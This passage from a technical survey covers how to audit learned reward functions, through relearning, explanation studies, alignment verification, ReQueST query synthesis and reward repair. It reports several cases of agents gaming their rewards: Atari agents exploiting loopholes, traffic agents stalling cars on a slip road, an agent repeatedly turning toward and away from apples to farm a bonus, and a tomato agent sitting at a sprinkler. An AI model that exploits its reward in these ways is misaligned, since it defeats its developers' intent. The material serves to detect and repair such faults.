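where each $\Delta$ is the improvement over the base policy and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. For each thing the new policy does, one works out how many times more often it does it than the base policy, then averages these ratios and subtracts 1.

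In the three-action example, the correlation is 0.84, which most people would call good. Always choosing *c* gives a $\chi^2$ of 999, and the formula allows the true reward to fall by up to 1.01 standard deviations. It actually falls by 1.00, so the guarantee could hardly be stronger in this case.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising changes in action probabilities, as language model developers do, gives no such guarantee in control tasks. For example, in their diabetes simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but they differ when a language model holds long conversations or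 uses tools.

Their experiments on control tasks compare both kinds of penalty on hand-written proxies. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions visited |
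|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, agents trained on the proxy did worse than the base policy in all four tasks. The penalty on actions barely helped in the pandemic task and didn't help in glucose control, while the penalty on visits helped in all four. But the researchers needed the true reward to find the best penalty strength, and a developer with a learned reward doesn't have the true one.

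An auditor has reason to compute the optimum without a penalty, to see which behavior the reward function scores highest, and again with the developer's penalty, to see how much of that behavior the agent is likely to learn.

### Training a second agent

Researchers who learn a reward from comparisons usually train an agent at the same time. The agent produces behaviour, labellers compare fragments of it, the reward model learns from the comparisons, the agent trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researchers report how well this agent performs. Its success doesn't show that the final reward function is good, because the agent trained on a series of reward functions and the labellers could correct its mistakes along the way.

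Relearning means freezing the final reward function and training a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They learned rewards for nine Atari games, froze the reward model from the most successful run in each, and trained new agents for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed, because the new agents had found loopholes in the reward function. Ibarz and colleagues note that when the reward model keeps learning alongside the agent, labellers can close such loopholes by marking the bad behaviour down as soon as the agent shows it often.

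McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devote *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to relearning, which means training a new agent on a learned reward. They call the agent trained alongside the reward the sampler and the new agent the relearner. In their view, a method whose rewards can't train a relearner has really learned a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward was only a training aid. This may be enough for someone who only wants that policy in that environment, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

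A program generated the labels by choosing between fragments according to the Bradley–Terry formula and a known true reward, so human habits or misunderstandings can't explain the failures.

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparison, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each training length, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each, for 50 relearning runs.

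As the budget grew, the samplers improved but the relearners got worse. Anyone who judged the reward by its sampler would have chosen the 8-million-step version, which was the worst for training a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues examined the comparisons for an explanation. In an example with the 8-million-step budget, the sampler was already good for most of the process, so nearly all the fragments showed high-scoring behaviour. With 1 million steps, the fragments covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on little besides good running overfits to it, and so gives poor guidance to a new agent, which starts by moving at random and must progress from bad behaviour to good.

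A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers allowed the relearner a little randomness in its choices. They could compute its policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so a poor result could not come from a failure to explore.

Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then trained five networks on different resamplings of the comparisons and averaged the networks' scores. With this averaged reward, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed any difference.

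The explanation is the same as for action *c*. Samplers mostly stayed in the inside room, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room, and the networks produced some high scores there that the data didn't justify. McKinney and colleagues call these reward delusions. If one of these scores is higher than every reward inside, the optimal policy goes to it. Separately trained networks tend to have their delusions in different places, so averaging their scores lowers the peaks. If the five errors at a given spot were independent, the average would vary about 45% as much as a single network's score. Averaging would not remove an error that all five networks share.

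Longer sampler training did not have this effect everywhere. In a 10 × 10 grid with a single goal in one corner, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and extra sampler training didn't hurt them, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards grew after about 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the optimum of the current reward in every round, leaving the relearner nothing new to find, or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

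The paper limits its claims because the environments and true rewards were simple, and HalfCheetah's reward is close to a weighted sum of its inputs. It leaves open whether the Atari failures have the same cause, and whether ensembles and shorter sampler training would help in larger systems.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports more favourable relearning results on simulated walking robots. On a two-legged walker, new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals. On a four-legged robot, they matched or beat the originals when the reward network had also learned to predict the effects of actions and had at least 200 comparisons. With more than 200, these new agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. Ordinary reward networks gave mixed results on the same robot, depending on the number of comparisons.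 The risk of relearning failure therefore varies with the task and the reward model's design, so an auditor has to test for it case by case.

### Is the reward at fault, or the training?

The main objection to relearning as an audit is that it tests the reward function and the training algorithm together. A weak algorithm can hide a bad reward, as when the corridor robot never discovers that parking is rewarded. It can also make a good reward look bad if the new agent never finds the behaviour with the highest reward.

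The objection is weak for the two-room result, where the researchers computed the policy directly, but more serious for HalfCheetah. If McKinney and colleagues are right that the reward guides agents poorly early in training, the behaviour it ranks highest might still be excellent running that the new agents failed to learn. That would be a defect in a reward meant for training, but a different one from ranking the wrong behaviour highest. The new agents' true returns don't show which defect the reward has.

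Scoring both agents with the frozen reward often shows whether the reward or the training is at fault. In the corridor, the parked robot earns 5 under the faulty reward, while the robot that walks to the goal, as people want, earns only 3.2. The reward is therefore wrong, however good or bad the training algorithm was. If the new agent had earned less than 3.2, training would have missed a policy with a higher reward, and the agent's bad behaviour would show little about the optimum. The Atari failures look like cases of a bad reward, since predicted reward rose as the game score fell. When no true score exists, a person can watch both agents and judge which behaves better.

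Repeating the training with different random seeds helps separate the effect of the reward from chance. If all five agents trained on one reward function fail and all five trained on another succeed, the difference probably lies in the rewards. If agents trained on the same reward split between success and failure, chance in training must play a part. This comparison requires several reward functions and several agents trained on each, which McKinney and colleagues had. Ibarz and colleagues froze one reward model per game, so their result shows that such failures occur but is weak evidence of how often.

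More seeds don't help if every agent is too weak to find the fault. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different strengths on nine faulty, hand-written rewards. In five cases, agents with larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, but the true goal was mainly to keep journeys short. Agents with small networks let their cars merge onto the motorway. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the slip road, which kept the main traffic fast but left the people in those cars stuck. An auditor who tested only small networks would have seen no problem, and no trend that suggested one would appear in larger networks.

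Longer training can expose a fault in the same way. In the Atari game Riverraid, when a reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and true reward rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training went on. Stronger agents don't always do worse, however. With another Riverraid reward, which favoured surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, agents with larger networks typically did better on both the proxy and the true reward, although some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level. Pan and colleagues designed their rewards to be faulty, so their results don't show how often learned rewards fail.

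Developers often tune a reward to suit one learning algorithm instead of testing it with stronger agents. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their reward functions. In all eight publications for which researchers described the process, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. A reward chosen this way may contain faults that the algorithm was too weak to exploit.

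Training with more seeds, for longer, or with stronger algorithms can therefore show that a reward is bad, but it can show that a reward is good only in environments small enough to solve exactly.

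## Can a person read an objective from its best and worst behaviour?

Even a perfectly computed optimum helps an audit only if someone notices what is wrong with it. The fault is easy to see in a robot that parks beside its goal. It is harder to see in a car that merges smoothly, because the car's reward function may put far too little weight on keeping a distance, and the fault may appear only in heavier traffic.

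### One best route, many reward functions

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and some further points for every muddy cell it crosses. The learned reward charges 2.5 points for mud, but the owner thinks a muddy cell is as bad as 4.5 extra steps. On the first map, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one muddy cell, while the dry route takes 10 steps. On the second map, the dry route takes only 7. Without discounting, the returns are:

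| Map | Route | Return, learned reward | Return, owner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Through the mud | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| First | Dry | −10 | −10 |
| Second | Through the mud | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Second | Dry | −7 | −7 |

On the first map, both reward functions make the muddy route best, so an owner watching the robot there would see the behaviour they wanted. On the second map, the robot still goes through the mud, but the owner would prefer it to go round. The robot's choice on the first map shows only that its penalty for mud is below 6, and on the second, that it is below 3.

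If every run lasts 20 steps, the trajectory that spends the most time in mud has the lowest return, whether the charge is 2.5, 4.5 or 100. This worst trajectory therefore shows that mud counts against the robot, which the best route on the first map doesn't, because a robot with no charge for mud would take that route too. But the worst trajectory doesn't show how large the charge is, and the owner disagrees with the robot only about its size.

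### Choosing examples that teach the most

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, asked which examples of a robot's behaviour would best teach people what it is optimising. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, as in the mud example, and assume that the viewer knows the features but not the weights $\theta$. After watching optimal trajectories $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ in different environments, the viewer's belief is

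$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

A perfect reasoner would set $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ to 1 if the trajectory is optimal for those weights and to 0 otherwise. Suppose this reasoner starts with eight equally likely penalties for mud: 0.5, 1.5, ..., 7.5. The first map rules out 6.5 and 7.5, which raises the probability of the right answer, 2.5, from 1/8 to 1/6. The second map alone would raise it to 1/3. On a third map, where the dry route is only 2 steps longer, the robot goes round the mud, which rules out 0.5 and 1.5. Huang and colleagues' program repeatedly picks the environment that most increases the probability of the true weights. Here it would show the second map and then the third, and stop because only 2.5 remains.

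Real viewers are less exact. On the second map, a charge of 3.5 would make the muddy route only half a point worse than the dry one, and few people would rule out that charge over so small a difference. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several models of an approximate viewer. In some, the viewer keeps any weights whose best trajectory is close enough to the one shown, while in others the viewer considers weights less likely the further their best trajectory is from it. Closeness could mean a similar reward, a similar path on the road or the same broad strategy, such as merging ahead of another car.

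The researchers tested these models with a simulated self-driving car. Its reward had five features: distance to the other car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning and distance from the goal. The program chose examples from 21,216 highway scenes, each with one other car. The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples chosen with one of six viewer models, five approximate and one exact. For each of six new scenes, they then picked which of four trajectories matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A wrong answer was scored as the negative of the confidence rating.

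The exact model chose a single scene because, in theory, that scene ruled out all other weights. People taught with it did significantly worse than those taught with the best approximate model (p = 0.025), which kept any weights that would produce a similar path. The other approximate models were not much better than the exact one. The researchers picked the best of five before making this comparison, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence for the best model's advantage. Showing more examples didn't help, as the correlation between their number and performance was only 0.03. In a follow-up, people who saw eight randomly chosen scenes did somewhat worse than those taught with the best model, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

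Performance depended more on whether people had seen both of the strategies available in a type of scene. Those who had seen only one, such as merging ahead of another car, tended to assume that the car always used it. They did worse on scenes that called for the other strategy than people who had seen neither. A count of helpful examples that accounted for this correlated with performance at 0.83, though the researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern. They then ran a new experiment with 53 people after exclusions, adding examples until every strategy appeared. The best model with this addition beat random scenes (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random scenes that covered every strategy did not clearly beat ordinary random ones (p = 0.159).

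An auditor who watches only a reward function's most alarming optimum could make the same mistake and conclude that the agent will always behave that way. The study also differs from an audit because participants had to predict what the car would do, and nobody asked them whether it drove as they would want. Its trajectories were true optima for the stated weights, but an auditor who has to train an agent can't be sure of getting a true optimum.

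### Showing behaviour or describing the reward

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, roboticists at MIT, compared displays of behaviour with other ways of explaining a reward. Their proposal, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), separates feature-based explanations, such as a list of weights, from behaviour-based ones. The baseline behaviour-based explanation shows an optimal trajectory and a least optimal one.

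*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested a broad range of ways to explain rewards to people, using rewards with different numbers of features. With more features, people understood the reward less well and had a higher mental workload, which is the demand a task makes relative to the mental resources a person has available. Telling people the reward directly worked well however many features there were, but giving them all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and they reduced workload when the reward was complicated.

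Understanding a reward also has two parts: knowing its features and weights, and knowing what behaviour follows from them. In *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the real one, and a statistical analysis of people's results found these two components behind them. The two don't always improve together. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) tested abstractions generated automatically by grouping situations with similar rewards, with a penalty for keeping too much detail. In both test domains, people understood the features better when the abstractions predicted the reward more accurately. More accurate abstractions went with a better understanding of the behaviour only in a grid navigation task, and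 not in a task about collecting coloured samples, where the explanations were harder to visualise.

Stating the reward directly is the explanation that performs best, but it requires features that people can name, and a neural network reward doesn't come with a list of them. An auditor may only be able to show people the reward's optimal behaviour, so it matters how badly they misread that behaviour.

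Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give some evidence in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from a real robot arm carrying a mug across a table. They told 12 people that the arm should keep the mug upright, stay near the table and avoid a laptop and people. The arm had learned a reward from demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. Each participant then gave corrective demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm perform its best trajectory under the learned reward, and after the arm named the feature it was uncertain about.

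The researchers retrained the reward on each person's demonstrations and measured the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, the average change was −0.018 without guidance, −0.016 after watching the arm and +0.021 after hearing the feature's name. Watching was therefore no better than having no guidance, and people who had watched often reported emphasising the wrong feature. Workload was about the same in all three conditions. Five people preferred watching and five preferred hearing the name.

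Much of the advantage of naming the feature came from the learning algorithm, which gave that feature more weight on the assumption that people had attended to it. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that an explanation improves demonstrations, but better evidence that people can know all four aims, watch a robot neglect one and still fail to identify it.

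Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, had better results with displayed behaviour. They had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. In one of two conditions, people watched five of the robot's trajectories after each round of teaching, with successes and failures shown in proportion to how often they occurred. Gu and colleagues report that watching the trajectories improved the robot's performance, the efficiency of the teaching and people's understanding of the robot. The task probably explains much of the contrast with Merker and colleagues' results. Anyone can see that a robot has missed its goal, but an arm that passes close to a laptop could be at fault in several ways. Gu and colleagues also showed five trajectories from different starting points, while Merker and colleagues showed one.

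### When a few questions are enough

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose giving a robot a short exam, which they compare to a driving test, instead of watching its behaviour. The robot passes if every policy optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's, so that its regret is zero from every starting state.

On maps that offer a choice between one muddy cell and a dry detour, two questions are enough to check the mud robot's reward. Does it rank a detour of 4 extra steps above the muddy cell, and does it rank the muddy cell above a detour of 5 extra steps? The owner would answer yes to both. If a robot's reward has a penalty of $c$ per step and $m$ for mud, answering yes to both means that $4c < m < 5c$. Only the ratio $m/c$ affects the choice of route, so any robot whose reward passes will choose the owner's route on all these maps.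 The learned reward, with a ratio of 2.5, fails the first question.

In general, each question about two trajectories tests one inequality,

$$w \cdot \left(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\right) > 0$$

where $w$ is the robot's weights, $A$ is the trajectory the person prefers and $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a trajectory, with discounting. In a small environment, a computer can list the inequalities needed to make the person's best action beat every worse one in every state. It then deletes those that follow from the others and turns the rest into questions. The inequality has to be strict, or a reward of zero everywhere would pass. In one grid, the person's reward was 50 for a green goal, −1 for white cells and −50 for water. Two questions were again enough: one checked that the robot ranked going to the goal above crossing more white cells, and the other that it ranked white cells above water.

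The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The robot acts optimally for its own reward. This costs nothing when the audit is about the reward function, since its optimum is what the exam certifies. It matters a great deal for a trained agent. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can certify an agent about which nothing else is known, because even an agent that acts at random might choose correctly every time.
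- The reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network could supply the features, with a weighted sum as its last layer. But a person can't easily say how much they value an internal activation of a network. If the tester does know the features, an exam is hardly necessary: with five features, the scores of five suitably different states are enough to calculate all the weights.
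- The tester can state their own reward. To relax this, Brown and colleagues inferred it from choices between trajectories in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, the best exams classified every test reward correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 questions that the person had answered. In a pilot with real people's choices, accuracy was 72%.

The fall to 72% is a reason for caution about using the method in practice, though a pilot can't show whether inconsistent answers, unsuitable features or something else caused it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, add that an exam of this kind can detect a bad reward but offers no way to repair it.

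### Which environments to test in

A certificate for one set of environments may not hold in another. A robot with a mud charge of 4.2 passes both questions above. On a map where the direct route crosses three muddy cells and the dry route is 13 steps longer, the robot goes through the mud, because 3 × 4.2 = 12.6 is less than 13. The owner, whose mud charge is 4.5, would go round, because 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 is more than 13. The loss here is half a point, but it grows with the amount of mud.

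Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can avoid this problem with just two environments, provided they can build any environments they like and see the robot's optimal action in every state. Passing then guarantees a small regret in all environments with the same states and reward, whatever the actions or discount factor. Two environments can still involve many checks, since the tester must check the robot's action in every state of each. The standard is also demanding, because the proof relies on the two rewards being close in every state. If they differ by no more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in any state, regret is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping regret to at most 1 in this way requires the rewards to agree to within 0.05.

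Without that much control, an auditor should look for environments in which plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. Huang and colleagues note that a car on an empty highway keeps to its lane and the speed limit almost regardless of how it trades safety against speed, so hours of such driving reveal very little about that trade-off. If another car is moved into the lane it wants to enter, it has to choose between the two. For the mud robot, the useful maps are those where the owner would consider the detour about as bad as crossing the mud. Huang and colleagues' results on coverage suggest adding maps where the detour is better and maps where it is worse, so that the viewer sees the robot both go round the mud and cross it.

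*CRED* (2026) automates this search by designing environments that separate candidate rewards, but it does this to learn a reward from people's preferences, not to audit one. In a user study where a robot was supposed to avoid crossing asphalt roads, the median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.78 for CRED, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods.

Such a search can separate only the candidates someone has thought to include. Mahmud and colleagues describe a car that learns from drivers who stop for pedestrians walking dogs. The drivers would stop for a pedestrian or a dog alone, but a reward that counts pedestrians and ignores dogs fits the recordings equally well. If every test scene with a dog also includes its owner, the car's best behaviour looks faultless, so exposing the error requires a scene with a dog alone on the road.

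## Can one find wrongly rewarded behaviour before deploying an agent?

An auditor can easily stage a scene with a dog alone on the road once someone has thought of it, but also needs to find scenes that nobody has thought of, preferably without sending a car out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses an optimiser to find them. Its method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), generates trajectories for a person to judge and uses those judgements to correct the reward model before any agent acts on it.

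### Searching for a trajectory

ReQueST begins with recordings of an environment, which may show nothing more purposeful than random actions. From these it trains a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a model of the states in which runs begin. Together they assign a probability to any imagined trajectory $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

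The program then searches for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a person's judgement of the trajectory would be, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. The search starts from some trajectory, calculates how a small change to each state and action would affect the total, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats. Only the trajectory changes, while the networks' weights stay fixed.

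A person labels each step of the result as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model then trains on the old and new labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with what the model scores high and low. The reward model consists of four networks that each estimate the probability of every label. In one of the tests, a good step is worth 1 point, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0. If the networks' average estimate is 60% good, 10% unsafe and 30% neutral, the reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

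Ideally, $J$ would be the improvement that the new labels bring to the deployed agent, but nobody can calculate that for an environment of realistic size. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and run a separate search for each:

| Search target | What the search maximises | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | How far the four networks' estimates differ from their average | Cases that the labels so far leave open |
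| Highest reward | Total predicted reward | Bad or pointless behaviour that the model scores as good |
| Lowest reward | Total predicted reward with its sign reversed | Harmless behaviour that the model scores as unsafe |
| Novelty | Distance from the trajectories already labelled | Mistakes in places where nobody has looked |

The lowest-reward search also supplies examples of real dangers, which recordings of ordinary behaviour may lack. The disagreement search can't find an error that all four networks share, but the other three searches can.

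The highest-reward search addresses the same question as relearning, but without training an agent. Applied to the faulty corridor reward, with 20 steps per trajectory and no discounting, it would find a trajectory in which the robot stays in cell 3 for 19 steps and leaves through cell 4 on the last, for a total of 12.5. With only two steps, the highest total is 3.5, for walking straight to the goal. A search can therefore miss a fault if its trajectories are too short for exploiting the fault to give the highest total.

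### How realistic should a trajectory be?

Suppose one trajectory scores 10 but has a probability of one in a million under the environment model, while another scores 3 and has a probability of one in ten. Their log probabilities are about −13.8 and −2.3. With $\lambda = 0$, the search ranks the first trajectory higher, by 10 to 3. With $\lambda = 1$, it ranks the second higher, by 0.7 to −3.8. The ranking switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.61.

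This has the same algebra as the KL penalty on a language model, but the constraint is different. The probability $p(\tau)$ has no term for how often anyone takes an action. Steering off the road at full speed is not penalised, however rarely drivers do it, as long as the car then moves as the dynamics model predicts. Unlike the KL penalty, $\lambda$ discourages only unusual starting states and implausible consequences. This helps an auditor, because a stronger agent may do things that no recorded agent did.

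At $\lambda = 0$, a state in a trajectory needn't follow from the one before it, so a car can jump across the map. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as $\lambda = \infty$, the dynamics model generates every state after the first, and the search sets only the starting state and the actions.

### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains, using programs to label steps according to a known true reward. They compared it with two baselines that collected behaviour in the training environment, one by running an agent that maximised the current learned reward and the other by acting at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

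In the navigation task, an agent must reach a goal region on a square map and avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the test it starts in the upper right, close to the trap, and has to go round it. Each ReQueST query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, so the search could query states inside the trap without an agent having to go there. The resulting reward model detected every unsafe state, and DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) reports a crash rate of 0%. The baselines' reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

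The search also revealed a wrongly rewarded behaviour. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting even higher reward further in that direction. The first reward-maximising queries therefore landed in the upper right corner, well past the goal. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later queries gathered inside the goal region.

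The second domain was recognising handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in training and 0 to 4 in the test. ReQueST's image generator had learned from all ten digits, so the search could produce the missing ones, while the baselines never saw them. In these two domains, the researchers deliberately kept the baselines from encountering what the test required. When they evaluated the reward models under training conditions instead, ReQueST only matched the baselines or did worse.

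The third domain, a car racing game played from images, is stronger evidence because training and test runs started in the same way. ReQueST still outperformed the baselines, mostly because their trajectories were repetitive and seldom left the road. In this domain it also clearly outperformed random sampling from the same environment model, whereas in the other two it only learned faster.

Reddy and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ and removed the search targets one at a time:

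| Domain | Best $\lambda$ | Targets whose removal hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Intermediate | Disagreement, and novelty while labels were few |
| Navigation | 0 (they tried only 0 and ∞) | Disagreement |
| Car racing | ∞ | Lowest reward |

Unrealistic queries helped where the test differed from training. But in the racing game, the images they produced were hard for a person to judge, and the unconstrained novelty search moved towards the blank area beyond the edge of the map. Lowest-reward queries mattered most in racing because they showed the car leaving the road, which rarely happens in ordinary driving. In the digit task, removing the novelty search helped when there were many labels, because the search kept producing similar images.

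In navigation, removing the highest-reward search did not reduce the reward model's overall accuracy, although an auditor would probably run that search first. But a query that exposes one serious fault may hardly change overall accuracy, so the ablation is a poor guide to which searches an auditor should run.

### Human labellers in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it tries to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to record data for the dynamics model. Labelling took only 10 hours. Contractors labelled each clip by drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. They first labelled 500 clips of random actions, then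 200 clips that the search had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

The finished ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent acting at random ate one and fell off in about half of its runs. A standard reinforcement learner ate all three, but only after falling more than 900 times in training. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than the standard learner, and all of those during its training were mistakes contractors made while recording. However, the study doesn't show how much the search itself contributed, because none of its four baselines leaves out the optimised clips.

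Deploying the agent also revealed a fault that the search had missed. The contractors' curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a hand-coded bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, looking back and repeating this. The search had optimised only the learned part of the reward, so it never tested the bonus. An audit has to cover the whole reward that the agent will optimise, including any hand-coded parts.

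Rahtz and colleagues found that the reward model's error on held-out labels was a poor guide to the agent's performance. They learned more by steering through the learned simulator themselves while watching a graph of the predicted reward. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) build a method on this idea in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They criticise ReQueST because users must wait while the computer optimises each round of queries. In their method, a person plays in the simulator for a few minutes, deliberately driving onto grass or into other cars. The person then compares clips of the driving and gives reasons for their preferences, such as a collision. In experiments with real users, this greatly reduced computing time and sometimes improved the deployed agent. For an audit, though, the method loses the main advantage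 of an optimiser, because people will mostly visit the dangers they already have in mind.

### Repairing overvalued behaviour

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues search by training agents in the environment itself, so every trajectory they examine is one that can happen there. Their method, preference-based reward repair, starts from a flawed reward function that a person wrote and adds a learned correction:

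$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward function. It pairs the agent's runs with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and a labeller picks the better run in each pair. If the labeller prefers the reference run but the reward function scores the agent's run higher, the reward function either overvalues something the agent did or undervalues something in the reference run.

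When the written reward wrongly ranks the agent's run above a reference run, a correction can either lower the agent's score or raise the reference run's. The comparison alone doesn't determine which, and ordinary preference learning might raise the reference run's score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties that favour lowering the agent's score. One discourages corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The other discourages corrections to the preferred run in pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly.

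In the corridor, the agent parks in cell 3 for a return of 5, while a reference robot walks to cell 4 for a return of 3.2. The labeller prefers the walk. Both enter cell 3, but only the agent stays there, so the correction can lower the reward for staying without changing the walk's return. Lowering that reward from 0.5 to any value below 0.3 makes walking to the goal optimal. The unwanted reward of 0.5 for entering cell 3 remains, but it no longer changes what the agent does.

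The experiments used four tasks with hand-written rewards known to go wrong: the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations and the tomato-watering grid that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The tomatoes were rearranged to make the grid harder. The pandemic reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so its optimal policy keeps restrictions high even when infections are low. In the grid, a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered, and the agent goes to it and stays there. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. Each round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task, which would be a heavy burden for human experts.

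After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better agents than any competing method in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, repair only matched learning a reward from scratch. The final agents outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and no competing method significantly outperformed repair once labelling had begun.

The competitors' failures show why the reference runs matter. One method compared the agent's runs only with one another. In the tomato grid, all of them headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way, so the corrections made that route more rewarding and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one because it supplied behaviour that the agent's own runs lacked, so the reference policy doesn't have to be good. Without the two penalties,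 however, the correction gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learned to copy it.

Repair can also stop too early. Suppose the written reward ranks four options A, B, C, D from best to worst, the true order is D, B, C, A, and the reference policy always chooses C. The first comparison, between A and C, lowers A in the ranking. The agent then chooses B, and the labeller agrees that B beats C, so the reward isn't corrected further and nobody learns that D is best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes that every possible pair of runs, one from each policy, is labelled correctly. In the tomato grid, performance fell when they made the labels noisier, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the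 time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the repaired rewards by training new agents on them with different random seeds. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, these agents came close to the best achievable performance when they trained for as long as the agents used during repair. With longer training, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task. In the glucose task they eventually deteriorated, probably because repair had corrected only the faults that agents could find within the original training time. The researchers advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during repair. This is sensible, but the check then shows only that the reward works up to that amount of optimisation.

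### What a search can miss

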